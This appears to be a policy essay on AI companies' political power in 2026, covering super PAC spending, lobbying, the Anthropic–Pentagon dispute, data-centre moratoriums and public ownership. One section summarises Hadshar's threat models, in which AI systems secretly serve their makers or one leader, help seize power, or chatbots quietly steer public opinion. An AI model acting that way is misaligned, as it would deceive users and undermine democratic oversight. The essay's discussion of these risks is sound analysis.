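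In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with the views of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. After they accounted for what the affluent and the interest groups wanted, the views of average citizens had almost no effect on policy. But other political scientists, using the same data, found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine in ten proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. Neither result covers proposals that pollsters never asked about.

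### Do AI's leaders act as one group?

AI executives often fight in public with each other and with officials. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election, then quarrelled with him within months of the inauguration. Musk has also sued OpenAI, which he co-founded. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive donate to opposing campaign groups. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

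These quarrels are good evidence against a single, united elite. However, Mills expected members of the elite to disagree, so the important question is how much choice their disagreements leave everyone else. The researcher Molly White told the public radio station WYSU (2026) that the fight between the campaign groups mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. One side wants light regulation of AI companies and the other wants stronger safeguards. Neither side represents voters who would prefer public ownership or a halt to construction.

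The industry does not win regularly, as Dahl's test requires. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation that many technology companies had supported. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. But in December 2025 Trump gave companies some of what the Senate had refused them, through an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

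### What AI groups spent on the midterms

Most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

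The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions on the condition that the money is not spent on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees its remaining money for campaigns. In the second quarter Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

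AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, by White's count. Trump's own super PAC spent $471 million (Greenwood, 2026, *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*), about six times as much.

Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups on Leading the Future's side had spent $22 million and those on Public First's side nearly $28 million. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, which brings its side to roughly $32 million. Everyone else therefore spent about $47 million. Most of that probably came from Public First, but some came from smaller groups with no known link to Anthropic.

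Leading the Future used far more than the $32 million counted as spending on House and Senate seats, which leaves out staff, state races and general advertising. It had raised over $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and finished with just over $20 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, says the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

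The table shows some of the races, using figures from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
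| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won in November |

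Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's law on AI safety. Leading the Future helped keep him out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI as an issue. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Does the money change who wins?

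A group's success rate is a poor guide to its influence. By the summer, candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 of 26 primaries, but a group can achieve this by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

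Losses can also mislead about the effect of political spending. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) notes that Democrats won control of Congress in November. Many Republicans would therefore have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which covers outside spending of every kind, found that 3% of the $345 million from the largest Republican group backed winners, compared with 100% of the spending from a large Democratic group. Differences in consultants' skill probably don't explain a gap that large.

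The same site found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. Donors prefer to back likely winners, so this figure cannot show how many of those candidates won because of the money. The economist Steven Levitt tried to solve this problem in 1994 by studying pairs of candidates who had run against each other more than once, so the candidates stayed the same while their spending changed. He found that an extra $100,000, worth about $250,000 today, moved the result by less than a third of a percentage point.

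Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that, on average, campaign contact and advertising persuaded almost nobody in general elections. They did find effects in primaries, where voters cannot choose between candidates by party. Other researchers have found that television advertising has a small effect in general elections, which is larger for lower offices than for president. The AI groups' money was therefore most likely to matter in primaries, where they spent nearly two-thirds of it. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went on contested general elections.

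A super PAC may also influence politicians without spending anything. A group with $10 million could frighten 50 legislators if each believed it would spend all of the money against them for voting for strict AI rules, even though it could spend the money only once. If they gave in, the records would show no spending and no defeat. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress came from this kind of fear, and that losing expensive races has weakened it. Leading the Future kept $31 million in reserve in July, enough to threaten many more candidates than it could have attacked.

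### Lobbying, appointments and access

Companies can also lobby politicians after an election. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, while OpenAI spent less than $2 million and Anthropic less than $1 million. Lobbyists give officials arguments, draft wording and technical advice. Some of this help is useful, because few members of Congress know how to train a model, but it also means they learn about AI from people with a stake in their decisions.

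Political donations help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the people coming were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them when the office had been told they were donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

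AI executives have had plenty of access to the Trump administration. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders gave millions of dollars for Trump's inauguration, and counts more than $180 million in later gifts to political groups tied to the industry. The centre, which campaigns for limits on political money, says the inaugural gifts brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. That influence is hard to prove because Trump favoured deregulation anyway. Andy Jassy's warning about Fable 5 shows that a chief executive may also get officials' attention by having information they need.

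Some people from the industry have gone into government. David Sacks was a technology investor before he advised Trump on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, came from Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including one each from OpenAI, Meta and the defence software company Palantir. Mills described similar movement between business, government and the military. A government that barred everyone with industry experience would struggle to supervise the industry, but these officials may hope to return to the companies they oversee.

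### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The government can also put pressure on AI companies. It is a large customer, it can restrict exports (as it did with Fable 5), and the president can use the Defense Production Act to make companies put military orders first. In early 2026 the Pentagon used its power as a customer against Anthropic and threatened to go much further.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's Claude became the first frontier model on the military's classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided that AI contracts should allow any lawful use. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use Anthropic prohibited, but that a supplier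 should not decide what the military may lawfully do.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to drop the restrictions. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply, or it might declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage American systems.

Amodei refused on February 26. He argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons on their own. He also thought surveillance law was out of date, because agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He added that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

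On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut the company off from Amazon and Google, which rent it computers. The formal notice in March was narrower. Anthropic read it as covering only the use of Claude in work on military contracts.

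OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the evening of February 27. It said the contract contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. A few days later, after heavy criticism, it added clearer wording on surveillance.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's label. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label, which was based on a different law. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies. The dispute was still in the courts when the Fable 5 letter arrived in June.

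The Pentagon had a reasonable point about who should decide how the military uses AI. Americans can vote out a president but not Dario Amodei, and few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose which wars its missiles may be used in. But the Pentagon could have acted on that principle by buying from another company, as Judge Lin pointed out. Instead, it tried to damage Anthropic's other business, which gave every AI company a reason to agree to the Pentagon's terms next time.

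The dispute also shows a weakness in the pluralist argument. Competition between AI companies made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic, because OpenAI was ready to take its place within hours. Judges did the most to restrain the government. Some staff at OpenAI and Google also took Anthropic's side in court, against their employers' commercial interest.

### Hadshar's account of extreme concentration

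Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to power concentration, worries that AI could leave a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. That would be much more extreme than lobbying or a contract dispute. No government or other institution has that much power today. She describes three ways this could happen, and is most worried about them happening together.

One danger is a seizure of power. Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part in a coup, much as Google's employees objected to their company's drone contract. That check would be far weaker if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, and obeyed one leader or secretly served the company that made them. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was partly about this, because it concerned who sets the limits on what a military AI system will do.

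Economic forces could have a similar effect without a coup. Hadshar considers that workers could lose their bargaining power, and that one country or company could become richer than the rest of the world combined. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and uses AI to grow by 20% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. Its output would exceed everyone else's combined in a little over seven years. No large economy has grown that fast for that long, and the calculation assumes that nobody copies the technology or refuses to trade.

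Hadshar calls the third danger "epistemic interference", anything that makes it harder for people to understand what is happening and organise against it. Companies and governments may keep their most capable systems secret. AI could also change faster than the public can follow, and chatbots that people rely on for advice might favour the companies that built them. Powerful people might use AI to produce a separate lobbying campaign for every member of Congress.

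Each of these would make the others easier. Wealth pays for political influence, people with influence can hide what they are doing, and a public that does not know what is happening cannot stop them from becoming richer. In a fictional example from Hadshar, a president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models built on one company's AI predict disaster if he does, and when citizens ask their chatbots about the merger, the chatbots argue for it. The proposal quietly disappears without anyone using force.

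### What people have observed so far

Nobody has used AI to take over a government. Hadshar acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and she describes her economic routes to concentrated power as "quite speculative". AI's owners are wealthy and spend money on politics, but they gained little from that spending in 2026.

There is more evidence about public understanding, which Hadshar considers the least studied of the three. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups ran advertisements in Illinois in March about resisting Trump, with only occasional hints at their industries. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Voters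 who saw only these messages could not have known that the underlying dispute was about regulating AI. Other lobbies have used the same tactic for years, and people made these advertisements misleading without help from advanced AI.

AI can also persuade people directly. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with chatbots. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the participants had agreed to take part, and outside an experiment people can ignore a chatbot or ask a different one. The study shows that a company could build a persuasive and unreliable political adviser, but it doesn't show that any company has used one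 to win an election.

Hadshar gives several reasons why she might be wrong about how likely or how bad extreme concentration would be. AI may turn out less powerful than she expects, or rivals may keep up with the leader. Voters, journalists and most of today's powerful people would lose if one small group took over, so they have good reason to resist. Concentration could also reduce other dangers, because a developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make weapons. Life might be comfortable under such rulers if AI made everyone rich. She replies that people would then depend entirely on their rulers' goodwill, and that the struggle to become the only developer could make companies more reckless.

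The strongest of these objections is that rivals and voters will resist, and the events of 2026 give it some support. AI companies opposed one another, voters turned down data centres and a judge stopped the president. But governments and companies still needed millions of workers then, so these events are weaker evidence about a future in which they do not.

Hadshar also worries that attempts to prevent concentration could backfire. Talking about the danger may prompt ambitious people to seize power, or start a race in which each side tries to seize it first. Giving officials more control over AI companies makes a company takeover less likely but could make it easier for the officials to take over. She therefore suggests sharing access to the most capable systems with Congress and outside auditors, and training AI to follow the law, so that no president or chief executive could simply order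 it to help them stay in power.

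## The argument that data centres are the wrong target

None of Rose Hadshar's suggestions for preventing extreme concentration of power involves stopping a data centre. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders also look elsewhere for remedies, although they applaud the people who organise against these buildings. The essay that Schneier and Sanders published in the Guardian in July 2026 depends on three premises:

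1. The concentration of wealth and power in AI companies is a greater danger than data centres.
2. Stopping data centres does little to reduce that concentration.
3. The fight over data centres draws attention away from remedies that would reduce it.

The argument needs its third premise, because people can oppose a data centre and also campaign for a tax on AI. Campaigning against data centres is a mistake only if it uses up attention, money or goodwill that would achieve more elsewhere. Even then, residents could have good reason to oppose a data centre that would harm them.

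### Is concentrated power the greater danger?

Schneier and Sanders call the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies the "greatest existential risk" facing society. Their main evidence is how much the companies hope to earn. American companies' spending on data centres in 2026 equals only about half the market for business software, and AI companies also want income that now goes to designers, managers, lawyers, teachers and doctors.

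Ambition is weak evidence of danger, though. AI has not yet replaced a large part of paid work, and the industry gained little from its election spending in 2026. Schneier and Sanders could reply that by the time the evidence is conclusive, the companies may be too strong to regulate. That is a good reason to act early, but the ranking of the two dangers still depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

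Their essay also weakens its own argument. They suggest that smaller models could end the current boom, much as the fibre-optic cable bubble burst in the early 2000s. But AI companies would then lose some of their power too, because customers could run models on their own laptops and phones. The companies might keep the rest by other means, such as supplying the software for running models on phones, as Apple and Google do.

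Schneier and Sanders treat the talk of catastrophe from OpenAI's and Anthropic's political allies mostly as marketing, since both companies profit when their products seem immensely powerful. But people who fear that AI could escape human control may see data centres as a sensible target whoever owns them, because halting construction would slow the training of more capable models. Their objection has little to do with water use or the power of billionaires.

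### How much construction opponents have stopped

Schneier and Sanders say that AI companies can tolerate losing many of their proposals, because campaigns mostly defeat speculative projects that might never have opened anyway. The best-known counts come from Data Center Watch, which 10a Labs runs. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that over two years opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. In 2025 opponents blocked or stalled about 48 projects worth $156 billion, according to figures that Taylor and Levin cite. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 more, worth about $130 billion, in three months.

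That $130 billion equals 17% of the roughly $750 billion that American companies are spending on data centres in 2026, but it does not show that opponents have stopped 17% of the boom. The $750 billion is one year's spending, while the $130 billion is the total announced value of projects that would take several years to build. It includes projects that are late but may still open, and some that might have failed without any opposition. Announced values are also unreliable. Reports have put the cost of the data centre in Saline Township, Michigan, at both $7 billion and $16 billion.

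Suppose, as a rough calculation, that opponents blocked 28% of the $130 billion outright, the same proportion as in the first report, and that companies would have spent the money evenly over four years. Opponents would then have prevented about $9 billion of spending in the first year (130 × 0.28 ÷ 4), or 1.2% of the 2026 total of $750 billion. But if they blocked as much in every quarter for four years, the effect would accumulate to about $146 billion a year, almost a fifth of the 2026 total. Both figures assume that companies would otherwise have built every project and did not move any of them elsewhere.

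Counting outright cancellations avoids some of these problems. The climate and energy publication Heatmap found 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023. Gizmodo (2026) reported that the 25 would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity and compared this with a forecast that American data centres will need 106 gigawatts by 2035. The loss is small relative to that forecast, at about 4%, but it is more than twice the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

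Most planned data centres face no organised opposition. In January 2026 residents or activists were contesting 99 of 770 planned projects, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*, and about 40% of projects that meet sustained opposition are cancelled. If all 99 met sustained opposition, about 40 would be cancelled, or one in twenty of those planned. Opponents also get credit for some delays that have other causes. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the data centres due in 2026 to be late, and Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, lists shortages of power and grid equipment among the reasons.

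### Saline Township

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,200 people near Ann Arbor. On September 10, 2025, its board voted four to one against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data centre meant for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued two days later (Inside Climate News, *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*). They relied on a Michigan rule against "exclusionary zoning". Under that rule, local governments may not completely ban a lawful and economically viable use of land if there is a demonstrated need for it (Michigan Public, 2026).

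The board gave in within weeks. Its lawyer, Fred Lucas, said the vote should not be taken as support for the data centre, because the trustees had to consider "what could happen to us and what could happen to this property", according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). The developer agreed to repair neighbours' wells if its operations dried them up. It also promised $4 million to preserve farmland, $2 million for community projects and $8 million for local fire services, Planet Detroit (2025) reported.

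Those payments total $14 million, or 0.2% of the lower estimate of the project's cost. Anthropic may pay $15 billion a year for xAI's data centres, and at that rate $14 million would rent them for about eight hours. A judge later refused to let a resident, Kathryn Haushalter, intervene in the settlement. By April 2026 the developer had its financing and major construction was under way. In July the township approved a much smaller tax break than a company behind the project had proposed.

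Schneier and Sanders use Saline as evidence that a well-funded project can overcome local opposition. It is good evidence of that, but weaker evidence of what a state could do. The township was weak because it had to obey Michigan's zoning rule and could not easily risk losing a lawsuit against a large developer. Michigan's legislature could change the rule, and it has far more money for lawyers.

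### Where rejected projects go

Rejecting a data centre does little damage to an AI company if the developer builds it somewhere else, as some developers try to do. When North Coventry Township in Pennsylvania turned down a small data centre in February 2026, the developer said it would look elsewhere, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *North Coventry residents and leaders reject data center plan* (2026). Cloverleaf Infrastructure dropped a site in Carlton, Wisconsin, after residents objected, but Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported that the company still wanted to build in the same part of the state.

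Developers scale back other projects instead of moving them. The Stratos project in Utah was to cover nearly three times the area of Manhattan, but its developer halved the plans after residents paid $15 each to file objections to a water transfer (Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026)).

These are only individual cases, and there seems to be no study of how many cancelled projects reappear. Moving also takes time. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that data centre operators see getting enough electricity as their main bottleneck, so a developer that loses a site with a grid connection may struggle to replace it. An AI company that has to wait another year to use its chips is worse off even if the data centre eventually opens.

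### The case for leverage

Astra Taylor and Saul Levin can therefore accept much of this evidence and still defend the campaign. They need to show only that companies will make concessions to avoid delay, not that the campaign will stop most construction. They quote the antitrust scholar Zephyr Teachout, who says "Google's not coming to any democratic table" unless people show force.

A halt to construction could also change what happens when politicians fail to agree. At present, a company that dislikes an AI law can lobby against it and keep building while Congress argues. If a halt ended only when Congress passed an AI law, the company would have to accept one or stop building. It would also have a strong reason to lobby for the weakest law that would end the halt.

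Taylor and Levin add that these fights bring together people who disagree about almost everything else. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) mentions conservative farmers in Michigan and suburban homeowners in Missouri. It likewise treats a moratorium as a way to win democratic control over AI, not as the goal.

Opponents have already won concessions beyond those in Saline and Utah. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, reviewed bills on data centres in American legislatures. The share of bills that created or increased incentives for building data centres fell from 32% in his 2025 review to 11% in the next set of bills. In August 2026 Representative Josh Riley of New York proposed a federal law that would make data centres pay for the power plants and lines they need.

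These concessions all concern buildings, land or the cost of electricity. None limits what an AI company may do with its models, how much of the market it may control or how much it may spend on elections. The campaign has clearly given residents leverage over data centres, but there is little sign yet that it gives them any over AI. Taylor and Levin could fairly answer that the movement is young and that companies are worried. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that when New York paused construction, the industry feared other states would follow.

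### What would end a halt

A moratorium gives the public leverage over AI companies only if it ends when those companies accept rules about AI. Most moratoriums that politicians have adopted or proposed end on a set date or when officials finish a study.

| Measure | What would end the halt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | New laws against the harms | Proposed in March 2026 |
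| Maine bill | 18 months passing | Vetoed in April 2026 |
| Seattle ordinance | One year passing | Adopted in June 2026 |
| New York executive order | An environmental study, expected to take about a year | Signed in July 2026 |
| Oklahoma bill | The date November 1, 2029 | Filed by March 2026 |

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez comes closest to what Taylor and Levin want. They say the halt would end as soon as there were laws that "actually constrain datacenter harms". Ocasio-Cortez described a broader condition in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now!, saying the halt would last until Congress had addressed several of AI's main harms. Companies could meet a condition that covers only harm from data centres by using clean electricity and quiet fans, while keeping all their power over AI, whereas Congress could use a condition that covers harm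 from AI itself to demand limits on the companies.

The bill also has a practical weakness. A Congress willing to halt construction would probably be willing to regulate AI directly. President Trump could veto either measure, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. For now the bill is mostly useful as a demand for campaigners to rally around.

Maine's bill was less ambitious, and its sponsor, Melanie Sachs, wanted to give the state 18 months to work out a suitable framework. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it but said she would have signed it with an exemption for the project at the old mill, which the town of Jay had already approved. Local leverage can therefore also help to defeat a ban, when a town wants the investment. Mills dropped out of her Senate primary days after the veto, leaving the race to Graham Platner, who had supported the ban. Taylor and Levin call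 this a warning to other politicians, but they do not show that the veto ended her campaign.

New York's order suspends state environmental permits that officials have discretion to refuse until the state has studied how data centres affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. The order sets no deadline, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026). None of the study's topics concerns the power of AI companies. New York is also a small market. It and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, against 11,275 in Virginia, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. Companies can probably do without New York for a year. The order may matter more as an example, since policies adopted in New York often spread, the Brookings researcher Darrell West told the same outlet.

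Texas has also paused permits for large data centres, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). That could matter far more to the industry, because companies have announced hundreds of projects there. It also shows that the idea has support outside the Democratic Party. The Guardian (2026) noted in an April editorial that the Texas Republican Party had already opposed construction without adequate environmental safeguards.

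Governors and legislators in other states were unsure in August about following New York, Aton reported. In October, lawmakers in Virginia, the country's largest data centre market, proposed moratoriums (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026)). In December, Governor Bob Ferguson of Washington backed tighter regulation, while environmental justice groups asked for a moratorium (Sundberg (2026), in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*). Local governments have gone much further, with more than 530 counties, cities and towns having restricted or banned data centres by August.

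### Would a moratorium concentrate power further?

In *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (Jacobin, April 2026), Holly Buck argues that a moratorium would defeat its own purpose by concentrating wealth further. She also expects companies to move the environmental damage to countries with weaker rules. Two Palantir executives argued similarly in the Washington Post that blocking data centres would keep AI expensive and so make it a tool of the rich. Taylor and Levin reply that if Palantir's leaders cared about economic justice, they would not promote a technology that their own chief executive expects to cause "deep societal upheavals".

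Scarcity is the most plausible reason to expect this result. If nobody can build new data centres while demand keeps growing, the owners of existing ones can charge more. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) calls a moratorium "political rationing". Clark and colleagues already report record-low vacancies, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026. After a rise of that size, a start-up spending $10 million a year on computing would pay $13 million for the same amount. Google, which owns its chips, would pay no more to use them and could charge the higher price to customers who rent them.

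A halt to construction would also leave companies free to put newer chips into their existing buildings. A hyperscaler with a hundred data centres could keep expanding this way for some time, but a newcomer with none could not start. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute, so they would depend more on companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Start-ups that compete with all of these companies would probably suffer most.

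However, concentration has also increased without a moratorium. The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, while they were building as fast as they could. They can afford most of the new data centres, so more construction does not necessarily mean more competition. Suppose they own 71 of every 100 chips and the industry doubles the total. Their share would fall to 65.5% if they bought 60 of the next 100 chips and rise to 75.5% if they bought 80, and a halt would prevent either change.

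Buck's claim is therefore more convincing about prices than about ownership. It is also much stronger for a long national halt than for a one-year pause in New York, which removes too little capacity to affect national computing prices. Legislators could reduce the risk by exempting the organisations they want to help. New York's order already exempts data centres used mainly for education or medical care.

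Taylor does not really answer the point about scarcity. She says that people need leverage before they can govern AI democratically, and that many do not want AI in their schools or workplaces. Someone who wants less AI may accept higher prices, but those prices could still give existing owners more power over people who keep using it.

### What opponents say they object to

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Heatmap asked voters the same question about a data centre near their homes four times in a year. In August 2025, about 43% supported one and 42% opposed it. A year later, 75% opposed one, and 61% of all voters were strongly opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

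Few opponents of data centres mention the power of AI companies unprompted. When Gallup asked them for reasons in their own words, half named the resources that data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth cited quality of life, and a similar share cited costs such as higher bills. Most of the few remaining answers were concerns about AI, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. The head of the firm that conducts Heatmap's polls told Pluribus News that growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs".

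An experiment by the polling firm Change Research supports this. In April 2026 it told some voters that data centres power technologies such as AI, and others only that they store and process data. National opposition was 55% in the first group and 51% in the second, and the groups hardly differed when asked about a data centre nearby (*Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 2026). *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that political opposition of the kind associated with Sanders's call for a pause made up only 13% of the posts against data centres.

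Concern about who profits appears in some polls. Fortune (2026) reported that 67% of voters cited rising energy bills and 59% cited the prospect that companies would keep most of the gains from AI. The figures total more than 100%, so people could evidently give more than one reason. Many people may agree that AI companies will take too much of the money, even if it isn't the first thing they think of when asked about a data centre.

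Support for a halt is less firm than it appears from the headline figures. In Clark and colleagues' survey, 35% of Americans supported a national ban, 20% opposed it and 45% were unsure. About a tenth of all respondents supported both some kind of ban and a data centre in their own county. In a poll by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, nearly half of respondents supported a temporary ban, but slightly more people would support a data centre near their home than oppose it (Axios (2026)). That is very different from the Gallup and Heatmap results, so the measured level of opposition depends partly on who asks and how.

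These answers are a problem for Taylor and Levin. If most opponents mainly want lower bills and enough water, a company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power and using less water. The coalition might then break up before it won any rules on AI. The answers also count against the view that the campaign's supporters would readily switch to fighting corporate power, because many joined for other reasons.

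### Does the fight crowd out regulation?

The best evidence on whether opposition to data centres changes public views on AI regulation comes from two surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center conducted about four months apart in 2026. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. That share should have fallen if anger about data centres were replacing concern about AI, and risen if the campaign against data centres were persuading people to support regulation.

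The same surveys suggest that people form the two opinions largely separately. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. But the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 64% of non-users and 60% of frequent users. However, four months is a short time, and the result would not show whether the campaign had made existing supporters of regulation more active.

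Schneier and Sanders are also more concerned about the political agenda than about opinion polls. Legislators can study only so many bills, and in the year to August 2026 they introduced almost 400 on data centres. Nobody has measured how many AI bills they would have written instead. New York, at least, has acted on both. Its legislature passed the data centre bill in June 2026, and the state already had an AI safety law.

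Brookings is more optimistic and presents the data centre campaign as part of a wider fight over who controls AI. It quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, who both warn that a few technology companies have too much power. But both senators were attacking those companies years before data centres became a national issue, so their agreement is poor evidence that the campaign has changed anyone's mind. Schneier and Sanders suggest connecting the two causes more directly, by having residents discuss a company's political spending as well as its water use when a developer proposes a data centre in their small town.

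## Forms of public ownership and what each transfers

A moratorium on data centres would leave AI companies with the same owners. Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a national moratorium with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, also wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. Others would nationalise the companies, build public computers to compete with them, or only tax them. Some of these plans would give the public money but no say over AI, while others would give it a say but no money.

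### Four rights

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights that different people can hold, and four of these rights matter most for AI. The right to income covers dividends, rent, fees and any rise in value. The right to decide covers shareholder votes, board seats and instructions to managers, including instructions about what a model may do. The right to use allows the holder to run the models or machines for their own purposes. The right to sell or close allows the holder to transfer the asset or shut it down.

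These rights are already split at Colossus 1, where xAI can collect rent or sell and Anthropic can use the chips. The US government also holds some of these rights without others. It took a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel in 2025, so it gains when the shares rise, but it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At U.S. Steel it has a "golden share", which pays nothing but lets it veto certain decisions. The government used that share to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois, according to the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank.

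The table shows which rights each proposal would give the public.

| Proposal | Income | Decide | Use | Sell or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's bill: half of each large AI company | Half | Half the votes, enough to block a measure but not to pass one | None | Could block a sale or closure that needs a shareholder vote |
| OpenAI's offer: 5% of each leading developer | 5% | Little or none | None | The public's own shares only |
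| Full nationalisation | All | All | On terms the government sets | Yes |
| Public option: a public AI service that competes with private ones | Any surplus from the service | That service only | Yes | That service only |
| Public compute: chips the government owns | Any fees | Who gets time on the chips | Yes, for approved users | Those chips only |
| Local utility: a data centre the town owns | Fees, usually set to cover costs | Site, power and prices, but not the models | Yes, for paying customers | That data centre only |
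| Purpose trust: trustees hold a company for a stated aim | Depends on the trust's rules | Trustees decide, not voters | Depends on the rules | Trustees, within the rules |
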